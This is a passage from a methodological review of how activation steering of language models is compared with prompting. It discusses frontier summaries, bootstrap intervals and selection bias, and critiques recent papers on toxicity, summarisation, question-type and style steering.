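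For steering in the example, with fidelity on one axis and the lower quality score on the other, the area measured from zero is

0.2 × 1.9 + 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 2.33

Each term is the area of one strip of the chart. The strip's width is the gain in fidelity from one strength to the next, and its height is the best quality available at that fidelity or above. The table gives the results for steering and prompting, with the unsteered model counted as an operating point for both.

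| Summary | Reference point | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Fidelity 0, quality 0 | 2.33 | 2.27 |
| Area | Fidelity 0, quality 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Volume, all three measures | 0 on each | 3.70 | 4.27 |

Steering wins narrowly in the first row and loses clearly in the other two, although the outputs are the same. Its win depends on strength 4, whose text is nearly unreadable but adds 0.08 to the area, more than steering's lead of 0.06. Raising the reference quality to 1 removes that contribution. The volume favours prompting even when measured from zero, because it multiplies the two quality scores, which widens the gap between good and poor text. Per unit of fidelity, prompt A counts for 1.8 in the area and strength 3 for 1.0, but in the volume they count for 1.9 × 1.8 = 3.42 and 1.1 × 1.0 = 1.1.

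Testing more points can also increase a method's area. Adding strength 2.5 could increase steering's area but not reduce it, and two prompts leave larger gaps in the staircase than a sweep of 14 strengths. Area is therefore useful for comparing versions of one method on the same grid, with the reference point fixed in advance and stated, but it is a poor way to decide between steering and prompting.

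### Noise in the frontier

Small measurement errors can change which points are dominated. Prompt B dominates strength 2 only because they tie at 1.5 on content. If their true scores are equal, random variation in a new sample would put strength 2 slightly ahead on content about half the time, returning it to the frontier even though it is 0.2 behind on both other measures. The more measures there are, the more likely a poor point is to reach the frontier by chance. An evaluator can reduce the problem by treating differences smaller than the measurement error as ties.

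To estimate that error, the evaluator can resample the data, a technique known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new set of concepts at random from those tested, allowing repeats, and then draw prompts within each concept in the same way.
2. Using this draw for every operating point, recalculate the averages and extract the frontier again.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains 95% of each point's scores, and how often each point was on the frontier.

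Resampling only the prompts shows how much the results depend on the wording of the requests, but not how they might change with different concepts. Using the same resample for all points matters because a hard prompt tends to lower every method's score. Sharing the resample also lets the evaluator calculate an interval for the difference between two methods, which is usually narrower than a reader would guess from two separate error bars. Luo and colleagues put 95% bootstrap intervals on their frontiers, using 10,000 resamples for the sentiment charts.

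A frontier also selects lucky points, and intervals don't correct for this. With the same random errors as in the earlier example of choosing a strength, the best-scoring of 14 equally good strengths looks, on average, 0.17 better than it is. The best-scoring of two equally good prompts looks only 0.06 better, so steering would appear to lead by 0.11 just because it had more attempts. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the frontier points on half of the prompts and plot their scores on the other half. Some points will be dominated on the second half, but the evaluator should leave them in the chart because removing them would repeat the selection.

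Recent work has not fully solved this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used cross-validation to choose two settings that define the steering vector, but then took the best-scoring of 11 strengths without cross-validation. Most of the other steering methods had a similar number of strengths to choose from, so the bias is probably similar across them, though methods with noisier scores gain more. But Angular Steering probably had more chances of a lucky score, because its selected settings are rotation angles from 0 to 350 degrees in steps of 10.

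The results also depend on when the evaluator averages over concepts. Suppose a method steers well towards anger at strength 3 and towards joy at strength 6:

| Strength | Anger: fidelity | Anger: quality | Joy: fidelity | Joy: quality | Average fidelity | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 95 | 50 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 60 |

With a quality threshold of 85, the method reaches a fidelity of 50 on a frontier drawn from scores averaged across emotions, and 80 when the strength is chosen separately for each emotion. The first figure applies when a user sets one strength for everything, and the second when a user tunes the strength for each concept. Both are legitimate, but tuning each concept means choosing among noisy scores many more times, so it needs held-out prompts even more.

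The choice can reverse a ranking. In the same paper, the averaged curve for PCA on emotions lies well below the one for difference of means. But when the researchers choose the strength for each emotion separately, PCA improves on the unsteered model by 249% and difference of means by 236%. They explain that PCA benefits more from individual tuning because its best strength varies more from one emotion to another.

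### Utility measured on unrelated text

Some frontiers put the model's general abilities on the quality axis instead of the quality of the steered text. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this in a study of toxicity. Their method decides for each token how much steering to apply:

h' = (1 − g) × h + g × (steered h)

Here g is the output, from 0 to 1, of a small classifier trained on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. For tokens that look neutral, g is near 0 and the activation barely changes, while for tokens that look toxic, g is near 1 and the steering takes full effect.

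The researchers applied this gate to three existing steering methods on three models, at strengths from 0 to 10. One set of charts plots the toxicity of the models' replies to provocative prompts against accuracy on MMLU, and another plots it against perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. At the same toxicity, the gated methods kept higher accuracy and lower perplexity than the ungated ones. This is good evidence that the gate limits damage to ordinary use, which is what the researchers wanted to test.

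The charts don't show whether the replies to provocative prompts make sense. Both quality measures use text that the gate is designed to leave alone, and an incoherent reply can score very well on toxicity because it contains nothing offensive. The researchers cut off their charts where perplexity rises by 3 points, to exclude nonsensical output, but they measure perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, not on the model's replies.

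In one of their own examples, they steered a model away from bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. On an unrelated prompt about an old man in a forest, ordinary steering made the model write about computer code, while the gated version continued the story. But on a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, which the gated methods were supposed to steer, one of them continued with nonsense, "He lives in the file" and a fragment of mathematics. A third chart, plotting toxicity against the judged coherence of the replies themselves, would show such failures.

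Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also publish one operating point per method, the strength with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. They report results for Qwen 2.5 7B. CAST, a method from another group, makes a single yes-or-no decision about whether to steer.

| Method | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
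| No steering | 29.39 | 10.66 | 74.19 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 14.19 | 11.12 | 73.05 |
| Contrastive activation addition, gated | 9.79 | 11.02 | 73.02 |
| CAST | 11.13 | 11.12 | 74.27 |

The researchers' claim that their method dominates the entire frontier is too strong for these three measures. The gated method has lower toxicity and perplexity than CAST, but its MMLU accuracy is 1.25 points lower, so neither dominates the other. Strictly, the gated method doesn't dominate the ungated version either, because its accuracy is 0.03 points lower. A handful of questions could reverse a gap that small, so it is reasonable to treat it as a tie. The 1.25-point gap is harder to dismiss, and a reader who cares mainly about general ability might choose CAST.

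### Frontiers from two different models

A frontier can also compare steering in two models, as in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026). Mack, Tou and colleagues built a 1.3-billion-parameter language model that passes its activations through a bottleneck in every layer. For each token, only 48 features from a fixed set of tens of thousands can be active. The researchers expected this to make steering safer, because later layers can discard the parts of a steering vector that don't match any active feature. They compared this model with an ordinary one of the same size and similar prediction accuracy, which they steered with sparse-autoencoder features.

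Both models continued 30 openings from news articles for each of 100 simple concepts, such as religion, space and war. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for concept and fluency from 0 to 2. The new model's concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary one, and its fluency fell more slowly as the strength increased.

Both peaks are very low. The judge's lowest non-zero score is 0.5, for "very subtle hints" of the concept, and even the higher peak is less than half of that. At most 46% of the new model's texts and 36% of the ordinary model's can therefore have shown any trace of the concept. The researchers give no margin of error for the 0.05 difference between the peaks. The difference could come from strong steering on a few concepts or faint hints on many, and a chart of averages can't distinguish the two.

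The fluency result needs careful interpretation because the two strength scales are unrelated. Mack and colleagues steered every layer of the new model, at strengths from 2 to 10, and a single layer of the ordinary one, at strengths from 20 to 75. They chose the method that worked better for each model in early tests. This is fair to both models, but the architecture and the steering method changed together, so the chart can't show which of them produced the gain. Testing both methods on both models would separate the two effects.

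## Putting prompting on the same chart as steering

Sweeping the steering strength traces a curve on a chart of target fidelity against quality, while a prompt adds a single point. The chart shows where steering starts to damage the text but not where prompting does, and one prompt may poorly represent what instructions can achieve. An evaluator can correct most of this by testing several prompts, giving both methods the same data and number of attempts, scoring both on the same requests with the same judge, and running steering on top of each prompt. Recent comparisons follow only some of these steps, and they disagree about which method is better.

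### Prompts of increasing insistence

A prompt can ask for more or less of the target, much as a larger strength pushes harder. For the basil question and the target of the sea, an evaluator could add nothing to the request, or one of these instructions:

1. Include an image from the sea if one fits.
2. Use images from the sea throughout.
3. Put an image from the sea in every sentence.
4. Write only about the sea, whatever the question.

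Each version is an operating point with its own scores. The order of the prompts is only a guess about how the model will respond, so the evaluator should place each one on the chart by its measured fidelity. Nobody would use the last instruction, but it is worth testing because a model that obeyed it would stop giving advice about basil, which shows that insistent prompts can also destroy content. A chart that included only the first instruction would make prompting look weak and harmless.

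The number of examples in the prompt gives a second scale. The evaluator can start the prompt with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 texts that show the target, and average the results over several random selections, because the choice and order of examples affect the result. The texts should come from the set that produced the steering vector, so that both methods use the same data.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared three prompts with eleven steering strengths. They asked thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to summarise dialogues, news articles and scientific papers, and tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading difficulty. The neutral prompt asked only for a summary. The encouraging and discouraging prompts added a phrase, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints" or its negative counterpart.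 None of the prompts contained examples. The researchers steered with difference-of-means vectors, built from 100 pairs of texts for most properties, at strengths of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2 and ±5.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B on news articles. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and the reading grade estimates the US school grade a reader would need to understand the text. For the reading grade, "encouraging" means asking for simple language and "discouraging" means asking for complex language.

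| Property | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Topical focus | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reading grade | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

For sentiment, the prompts cover about the same range as steering strengths from −1 to 1, and steering can go much further. For reading grade, the prompts cover a wider range than steering does, and the steered text gets harder to read again between strengths 1 and 2. The discouraging prompt hardly reduces topical focus, but the two methods had different tasks, because the prompt only asked for the article's second topic while negative steering pushes directly away from the first.

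Braun and colleagues conclude that steering gives stronger control than prompting in small models and about equal control in larger ones. They also find that prompting hardly affects quality. Both findings apply to mild prompts. None of the sentiment prompts told the model to report only the good news. Such a prompt might have brought the score closer to 0.79, and it might also have made the summaries less accurate.

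### Checking summaries against their source

Summaries suit this comparison because an evaluator can check them against a source. Braun and colleagues measured fluency with perplexity and the share of two-word and two-character sequences that were distinct. For content, they used BERTScore and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, to compare each summary with a human-written one. To validate these metrics, they had GPT-5-mini rate a subset of summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the article, fluency and simplicity. These are some of the results for steering reading difficulty:

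| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Simplicity peaks at a strength of 0.5, which dominates strengths 1.5 and 2 on the three judged scores. Between strengths 0 and 1, BERTScore falls by 0.06 but faithfulness by only 0.01, probably because BERTScore penalises the change to simpler words. The judge's faithfulness score is therefore the better measure of content here. But the published ratings, which are the most direct check on content, cover only steering and not prompting.

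Sentiment steering damages content in a way that is easy to miss, because a sentiment classifier would still count the output as a success. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B summarised an article in which criticism on social media forced Finnair to withdraw a claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine. Steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the model wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Braun and colleagues found that models invented facts to fit the target more often under sentiment steering than under reading-difficulty steering. At higher strengths, the summaries became repeated words.

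### Equal effort in tuning

Researchers often report steering at the best of many settings and prompting with a single wording. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models towards seven types of question, asking for one question about a debate topic such as compulsory voting. Morise built the vectors from sparse-autoencoder features, choosing vectors that would bring the features' firing rates closer to those on example questions of the target type. The request didn't name the type when the model was steered, whereas the prompting baseline included an instruction that specified it. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, picked the type that best fitted each question and rated from 0 to 5 whether the output was a single clean question.

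The table shows how often the judge's choice matched the target on 200 topics for Gemma 2 9B. The steering figures come from the best setting with a format score of at least 4.9.

| Question type | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 79% | 80% | 97.5% |
| Causes | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Scope | 64% | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 95.5% | 96% | 100% |
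| Implementation | 99.5% | 100% | 75% |
| Evidence | 76% | 99.5% | 91% |
| Alternatives | 96.5% | 94% | 91% |

Steering at layer 31 beats prompting on five of the seven types and averages 95% against prompting's 82%. About three quarters of that lead comes from one type, scope. Without scope, steering averages 95% and prompting 91%.

The prompt's poor result on scope may reflect a mismatch between the instruction and the judge's definition. To make training examples, Morise had another model write 16,000 questions of each type and kept those that the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, assigned to the intended type. The judge accepted 64% of the scope questions and between 89% and 98% of the other types, so direct instructions to a different model also often failed to produce what the judge counted as a scope question. The steering vector was trained only on accepted questions, which gave it information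 about the judge's definition that the prompt apparently lacked. A prompt containing a few accepted questions would have been a fairer comparison, though Morise does not give the wording of the prompts.

Steering also had more chances to score well by luck. Morise tested 17 coefficients, ten of them positive, with two versions of the vector, which gives 20 settings with a positive strength at each layer. If all 20 had a true match rate of 90% and independent errors, the best would score about 94% on 200 topics by chance. The actual bias from picking the best setting is probably smaller, since the settings shared topics and many were clearly worse than the best. It could still account for steering's lead on alternatives at layer 31, which is six topics.

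Morise applies the quality threshold unevenly in the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering had to reach a format score of at least 4.5, but the prompts for evidence and alternatives scored 4.08. Morise still reports match rates of 54.5% and 77% for them, compared with 85% and 89.5% for steering. Under the rule applied to steering, neither prompt would qualify, though a prompt that insisted on a single question with no preface might have. For causes, prompting matched 85.5% of the time and Morise's steering method only 44%.

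An evaluator can give both methods the same number of attempts by testing as many candidate prompts as steering settings. Fourteen strengths at three layers make 42 settings, so a person or a language model can write 42 prompts using the same description and example texts. If a language model revises its prompts after seeing the judge's scores, every scored version counts toward the 42. The evaluator then chooses the best steering settings and prompts on one set of requests and reports their scores on another.

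Macocco and colleagues put less effort into optimising prompting than steering, but prompting still won one of their two tasks, adding concepts. For each concept, they had a model write 400 sentences, which they used for both fine-tuning and steering. Fine-tuning also got a small search over its settings. For prompting, they sampled at random from ten fixed templates, such as "You are an expert of carrots", so its score reflects an average template and not the best one. Because prompting beat steering despite this disadvantage, the result is stronger than it would have been had prompting received the extra tuning.

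### Automatic feature steering on exam questions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite limitation, because it tested both methods at only one setting. The steering method was Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that turns a short description, such as "be funny", into changes to sparse-autoencoder features. The prompting baseline added the same description to the request. The researchers used 14 behaviours and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and asked the models to reason before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured accuracy against the answer key, a direct check on content that most open-ended tasks lack.

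| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

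Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it greatly reduced coherence and accuracy. With the smaller model, steering towards an educational tone cut accuracy to 24.7%, about what random guessing among four options would give. Some of these errors may be formatting errors, since the researchers counted any response without a valid answer tag as wrong. But they also found that such responses were usually incoherent, so the missing tags are also a sign that steering damaged the output.

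Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because prompting raised the behaviour score of the 70B model by only 0.02. Some traits had little room to improve, since answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for professionalism without any instruction. But humour scored 1.0, so the average could have risen. A prompt that changes almost nothing will preserve coherence and accuracy. More insistent prompts are needed to measure how much prompting reduces them when it does change behaviour.

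The steering point is just as incomplete, because the researchers tested only the tool's default strength. They justify this as the setting users would encounter, but acknowledge that a weaker one might preserve more quality. A coherence of 2.24 suggests that the default was too strong for the 8B model. At half that strength, Auto Steer might have matched prompting's behaviour score with far less damage, or it might have had no effect, and we can't tell which from the data.

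When comparing prompting with steering, an evaluator should show the judge the original request for every output, without the added instruction. Otherwise the judge rates the relevance of prompted and steered outputs against different requests, and the added instruction reveals which outputs came from prompting.

### Steering on top of a prompt

Every steering curve starts from a prompt at zero strength, usually the plain request. An evaluator can draw more curves by steering each of the graded prompts across the same strengths. Four prompts at six strengths give 24 operating points, and each curve begins at the point its prompt reaches without steering. The chart then shows whether steering improves on a good prompt or only on a weak one.

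Sprejer and colleagues tested one such combination, prompting plus Auto Steer. On the 8B model, it beat Auto Steer alone on all three measures, so Auto Steer alone is dominated and the frontier consists of prompting and the combination. On the 70B model, the combination had higher coherence and accuracy than Auto Steer alone but a lower behaviour score, so neither dominates the other. Because adding the prompt to Auto Steer raised the behaviour score on the 8B model but lowered it on the 70B model, they consider it inconclusive whether the effects of prompting and steering add up.

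Braun and colleagues paired the encouraging prompt with positive strengths and the discouraging prompt with negative ones. For Gemma 3 12B, this combination moved the average sentiment to about ±0.5 at strengths of ±0.5, whereas steering alone needed strengths of about ±1.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, toxicity rose sharply at moderate strengths only when they combined prompting with steering. But when they steered for topic, the combination made the summaries less similar to the human-written ones than steering alone did at the same strength, especially at strengths above 1.

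These results are compatible, because the combination can be worse at equal strength but better at equal effect. Braun and colleagues conclude that the combination offers the best trade-off, but they plot control and quality separately against strength, so readers have to work out the quality at each level of control themselves. The combination's benefit may also be small for some properties. On Llama 3.1 8B, similarity to the human-written summaries stayed stable when sentiment was steered at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If Gemma behaves the same way, reducing the strength from 1.5 to 0.5 would improve measured quality very little.

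The design also hides how much the prompt contributes. The combined curve uses the neutral prompt at a strength of zero, but both the encouraging prompt and a steering vector at 0.5. On Llama 3.2 1B, the encouraging prompt alone raised sentiment by 0.35, so it could account for much of any increase between those two points. Starting each curve from its own prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from that of steering.

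### Why the comparisons disagree

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. In their base models, Macocco and colleagues found that steering methods with high concept scores lost much of their fluency and ability to follow instructions, while prompting and fine-tuning scored higher on both concept and fluency. For removing toxicity, however, all three steering methods beat prompting and fine-tuning, often by a wide margin. A prompt can add a concept by naming it, but in the toxicity test the detoxifying instruction had to compete with requests designed to provoke toxic text. A steering vector acts on the activations regardless of the request.

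Prompt quality may also have contributed to that reversal. The steering methods learned from 356 toxic and 379 harmless texts, while prompting used ten fixed instructions from an earlier study. Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that optimised prompts might do better. The judge's safety training also often stopped it from rating how well responses to toxic requests followed instructions. Steering's advantage at removing toxicity was therefore measured without a reliable check on content, and a response that abandoned the request could have counted as a success.

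Braun and colleagues could not test this reversal, because their unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity to remove. When they tried to add toxicity, steering alone produced it only at strengths that also broke the summaries. They attribute this to the models' safety training against toxic text, which made the task harder than adding carrots to a story.

The effect of instruction tuning on steering is harder to assess. Macocco and colleagues found that steering barely raised the concept scores of instruction-tuned models, and that most of their outputs were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. But Morise steered instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma to match rates above 90% for several question types, so instruction tuning alone doesn't prevent steering. Steering strength is a likely reason for the difference. The steered instruction-tuned models in Macocco and colleagues'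 study stayed almost perfectly fluent, which suggests that they were not close to breakdown and that a stronger vector might have produced the concept. Sweeping the settings where a method allows it, as Macocco and colleagues recommend, would test this explanation.

Braun and colleagues, Macocco and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues in AxBench all found that prompting improves with model size. This helps explain why steering beat prompting on the smallest summarisation models but not on the larger ones. The results for steering conflict. Braun and colleagues found that larger models gave stronger control with less damage, while Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew. Sprejer and colleagues found that steering changed behaviour slightly less on the larger model but did much less damage.

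Both teams used Qwen3 at 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the choice of models can't explain this conflict. But Braun and colleagues added vectors to the residual stream in middle-to-late layers, while Macocco and colleagues changed attention outputs or normalisation layers, depending on the method. The targets also differed, with one team asking a model to present an article's contents in a particular way and the other asking for a concept unrelated to the request. Steering the same Qwen3 models on both tasks, with the same vectors and a full range of strengths, would show whether the task or the method reverses the effect of size.

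## Reporting when the target is given only by examples

When the target is one author's style, evaluators have to measure target fidelity by comparing the output with that author's texts, and an output can score high without capturing the style. A prompted model can copy wording from the examples, and a steering vector built from one author's texts can encode their subject matter as well as their style. Evaluators therefore need to report overlap with the examples and change in length alongside target fidelity, coherence and content preservation.

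A style score can hide a lot of copying. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) found this in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write like 30 literary authors. Each request specified the content, such as a stranded group working together to survive. They compared a version of the model that started from weights already trained on the authors' passages with one that didn't. The style score came from six classifiers that guess a text's author, LLM judges rated content, and BLEU measured word overlap with the author's training texts. All scores run from 0 to 100.

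| Version | Style | Content | Overlap with the author's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from weights trained on the authors' passages | 54.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| Started without them | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

The two versions differ by one point on style, but the first ignored the requested content far more often and reused much more of the authors' wording.

### How A3S chooses a direction and a strength

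Tran and colleagues' Aspect-Aware Activation Steering (A3S) rewrites a source text in the style of an example. They tested it on 3,600 pairings of a Reddit comment with a target author, 1,496 tweets and 100 longer posts. The source and the example come from different authors, so any subject matter that leaked from the example into the output would lower the scores for preserving meaning.

The steering vector combines the directions for four aspects of style: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. Because a plain average would partly cancel the directions where they disagree, the researchers give more weight to values that are large compared with those for the other aspects, and to directions that agree with the rest. On development data, this raised one style score from 0.442 to 0.485.

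A strength that suits one input can ruin another, so the researchers search for a separate strength, between 0 and 1, for each input:

1. On a sample input, find the largest strength at which the text does not degenerate, by repeatedly halving the range.
2. For each new input, start from the average of the strengths found so far. If the text is valid, raise the strength in steps of 0.05 until it degenerates, then go back one step. If the text has already degenerated, lower the strength until it recovers.
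3. Within 0.05 of that value, look for the strength with the highest value of

J = α × output length / (1 + collapse penalty)

Text counts as degenerate if it ends by repeating the preceding passage, if it reaches the token limit when the model assigns less than a 10% probability to stopping there, or if the collapse penalty exceeds 5. The penalty grows as the steered model's next-token probabilities move away from the unsteered model's and as they concentrate on a few tokens. For example, if the search starts at a strength of 0.50 and the text is valid at 0.55 and 0.60 but loops at 0.65, the search returns to 0.60 and refines the strength between 0.55 and 0.65.

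The search uses no style or meaning scores, so it can't inflate them by picking results that scored well by chance, but it doesn't directly check whether the rewrite keeps the source's meaning. The formula also favours longer outputs, which is another reason to report length.

### Reading the A3S results

Tran and colleagues use three style models, LUAR, StyleCAV and StyleDistance, and the next table gives the Towards scores of the first two. They compare the meaning of the output and the source using SBERT, an embedding similarity, and MIS, which uses a model to judge whether each text implies the other. They measure copying by calculating ROUGE between the output and the example. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Length is the number of characters in the output divided by the number in the source.

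The table shows results with Qwen3-4B as the base model. RG is a prompting method that first has the model analyse the example's register, such as its formality. Global Steering, from *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), steers with one vector, computed by contrasting the author's texts with neutral ones. TinyStyler is a small model that other researchers trained for this task, partly on Reddit data, so its scores don't depend on Qwen.

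| Texts | Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | SBERT | MIS | ROUGE-L | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Simple prompting | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.457 | 0.411 | 14.26 |
| | RG | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.074 | 25.56 |
| | Global Steering | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.732 | 0.045 | 1.58 |
| | TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.637 | 0.068 | 4.40 |
| | A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.044 | 1.26 |
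| Tweets | Simple prompting | 0.814 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.558 | 0.428 | 4.40 |
| | RG | 0.712 | 0.431 | 0.795 | 0.760 | 0.088 | 3.50 |
| | Global Steering | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.052 | 1.20 |
| | TinyStyler | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.746 | 0.706 | 0.095 | 2.33 |
| | A3S | 0.742 | 0.756 | 0.748 | 0.841 | 0.050 | 1.16 |
| Long posts | Simple prompting | 0.767 | 0.747 | 0.649 | 0.314 | 0.370 | 1.50 |
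| | RG | 0.649 | 0.612 | 0.926 | 0.585 | 0.104 | 1.25 |
| | Global Steering | 0.658 | 0.701 | 0.836 | 0.484 | 0.103 | 0.97 |
| | TinyStyler | 0.628 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.252 | 0.083 | 0.32 |
| | A3S | 0.674 | 0.715 | 0.863 | 0.521 | 0.103 | 1.00 |

Simple prompting has the highest LUAR score on all three sets, but its output overlaps with the example four to nine times as much as A3S's does. Tran and colleagues print its scores in grey and leave them out of the ranking. A model that returned the example unchanged would get a perfect Towards score of 1, so readers can't detect copying from the style columns alone.

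Overlap is also biased by output length, because ROUGE usually combines the share of the output that matches the example with the share of the example that the output reproduces. If the example has 200 words, a 20-word output copied entirely from it scores only 0.18. A 200-word output that shares 50 words with the example, in order, scores 0.25. Short outputs therefore look more original than they are, which partly explains the low overlap of A3S on Reddit. On the long posts, A3S, RG and Global Steering all score about 0.10, which may be no more than any two long English texts share through common words.

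Length also affects the comparison with TinyStyler, whose outputs were 4.4 times as long as the Reddit comments and 2.3 times as long as the tweets, but only a third as long as the long posts. Tran and colleagues point out that longer outputs give a style embedding more text to match. TinyStyler beats A3S on StyleCAV for the Reddit comments and tweets, but it also takes StyleCAV embeddings as input, which may favour it.

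An average length ratio near 1 can hide large changes in individual outputs. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base model, A3S rewrites of Reddit comments averaged 0.88 times the source's length, but the typical rewrite was about 40% longer or shorter than its source. Reporting the share of outputs that grew by more than 10% is also useful. That share was 11% for this version of A3S and 69% for TinyStyler.

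A3S preserves meaning better than TinyStyler and Global Steering on every set, by both SBERT and MIS. RG beats A3S on SBERT for tweets and long posts, and on MIS for long posts, so a reader who cares most about meaning might prefer the RG prompt for those texts. The results also depend on the base model, because with Llama the SBERT score of A3S on tweets drops from 0.748 to 0.551, well below the 0.704 of Global Steering.

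### What the preference tests cover

The automatic scores don't settle the comparison between A3S and TinyStyler, so Tran and colleagues also asked people to compare them on 70 Reddit items, with three judgments per item. People preferred A3S 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred A3S 61.6% of the time (95% interval 53.3% to 69.7%). GPT-4.1 preferred A3S more often, in 71.2% of untied comparisons on Reddit, 80.8% on tweets and 93.9% on long posts.

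The researchers chose the 70 items with the shortest texts, including the outputs, to reduce how much the annotators had to read. This probably excluded the cases where TinyStyler lengthened the text most. GPT-4.1 judged only style. The annotators answered separate questions about style and meaning, but the paper reports only one set of human preferences and doesn't specify which question it comes from. Neither test compared A3S with a prompt, although RG preserved meaning better on two sets.

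The evaluation does not measure fluency or coherence directly. One A3S rewrite of a comment about the footballer Marco Verratti begins "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!". The capitals may suit an example full of shouting, but "UNTACHOOL" is not a word, and the search's checks for repetition and drift did not filter it out. Another rewrite tells the commenter that he is wrong to assume Wayne Rooney is for sale, but omits the reason given in the original, the manager's plans for Rooney.

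### What the strength search gains

Tran and colleagues compared the search with fixed strengths on Reddit development data, using Llama. The negative StyleCAV values at weak strengths show that these style scores are plain cosines, which are not on the same scale as the Towards scores above.

| Strength | LUAR | StyleCAV | SBERT | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.118 | −0.220 | 0.863 | 0.910 |
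| 0.3 | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| 0.4 | 0.199 | 0.307 | 0.874 | 0.827 |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.409 | 0.761 | 0.704 |
| 0.6 | 0.274 | 0.385 | 0.689 | 0.617 |
| 0.7 | 0.312 | 0.344 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.311 | 0.296 | 0.348 |
| Search per input | 0.303 | 0.480 | 0.694 | 0.643 |

The search beats a fixed strength of 0.6 on all four measures. Compared with 0.5, it scores 0.07 higher on StyleCAV and 0.07 lower on SBERT, so the choice between them depends on whether the reader cares more about matching the style or keeping the meaning. The researchers' claim that the search outperforms every fixed setting on the frontier is therefore too strong, since 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 all keep more of the meaning.

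LUAR keeps rising up to a strength of 0.9, where the text keeps little of the source's meaning, while StyleCAV peaks at 0.5. An evaluator who picked the strength by LUAR alone would choose the worst text in the table. A3S leads most consistently on LUAR, but because LUAR can rise as meaning is lost, small leads such as 0.665 against 0.660 for Global Steering on Reddit deserve little weight.

On Qwen, searching for the steering strength gave higher scores than fixing it at 0.5, both on StyleCAV (0.756 against 0.704) and on SBERT (0.848 against 0.819). The search also improved both scores for Global Steering and for another steering method. If a paper uses the search only for its own method, gains from tuning will look like gains from its steering vector. The search needs about six extra generations per input.

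### Subject matter in the steering vector

A vector that contrasts one author with others will usually contain what the author writes about. As a simplification, suppose that a text's average activation is the sum of a content part c and a style part s. Then

author − other authors = (c_author − c_others) + (s_author − s_others)

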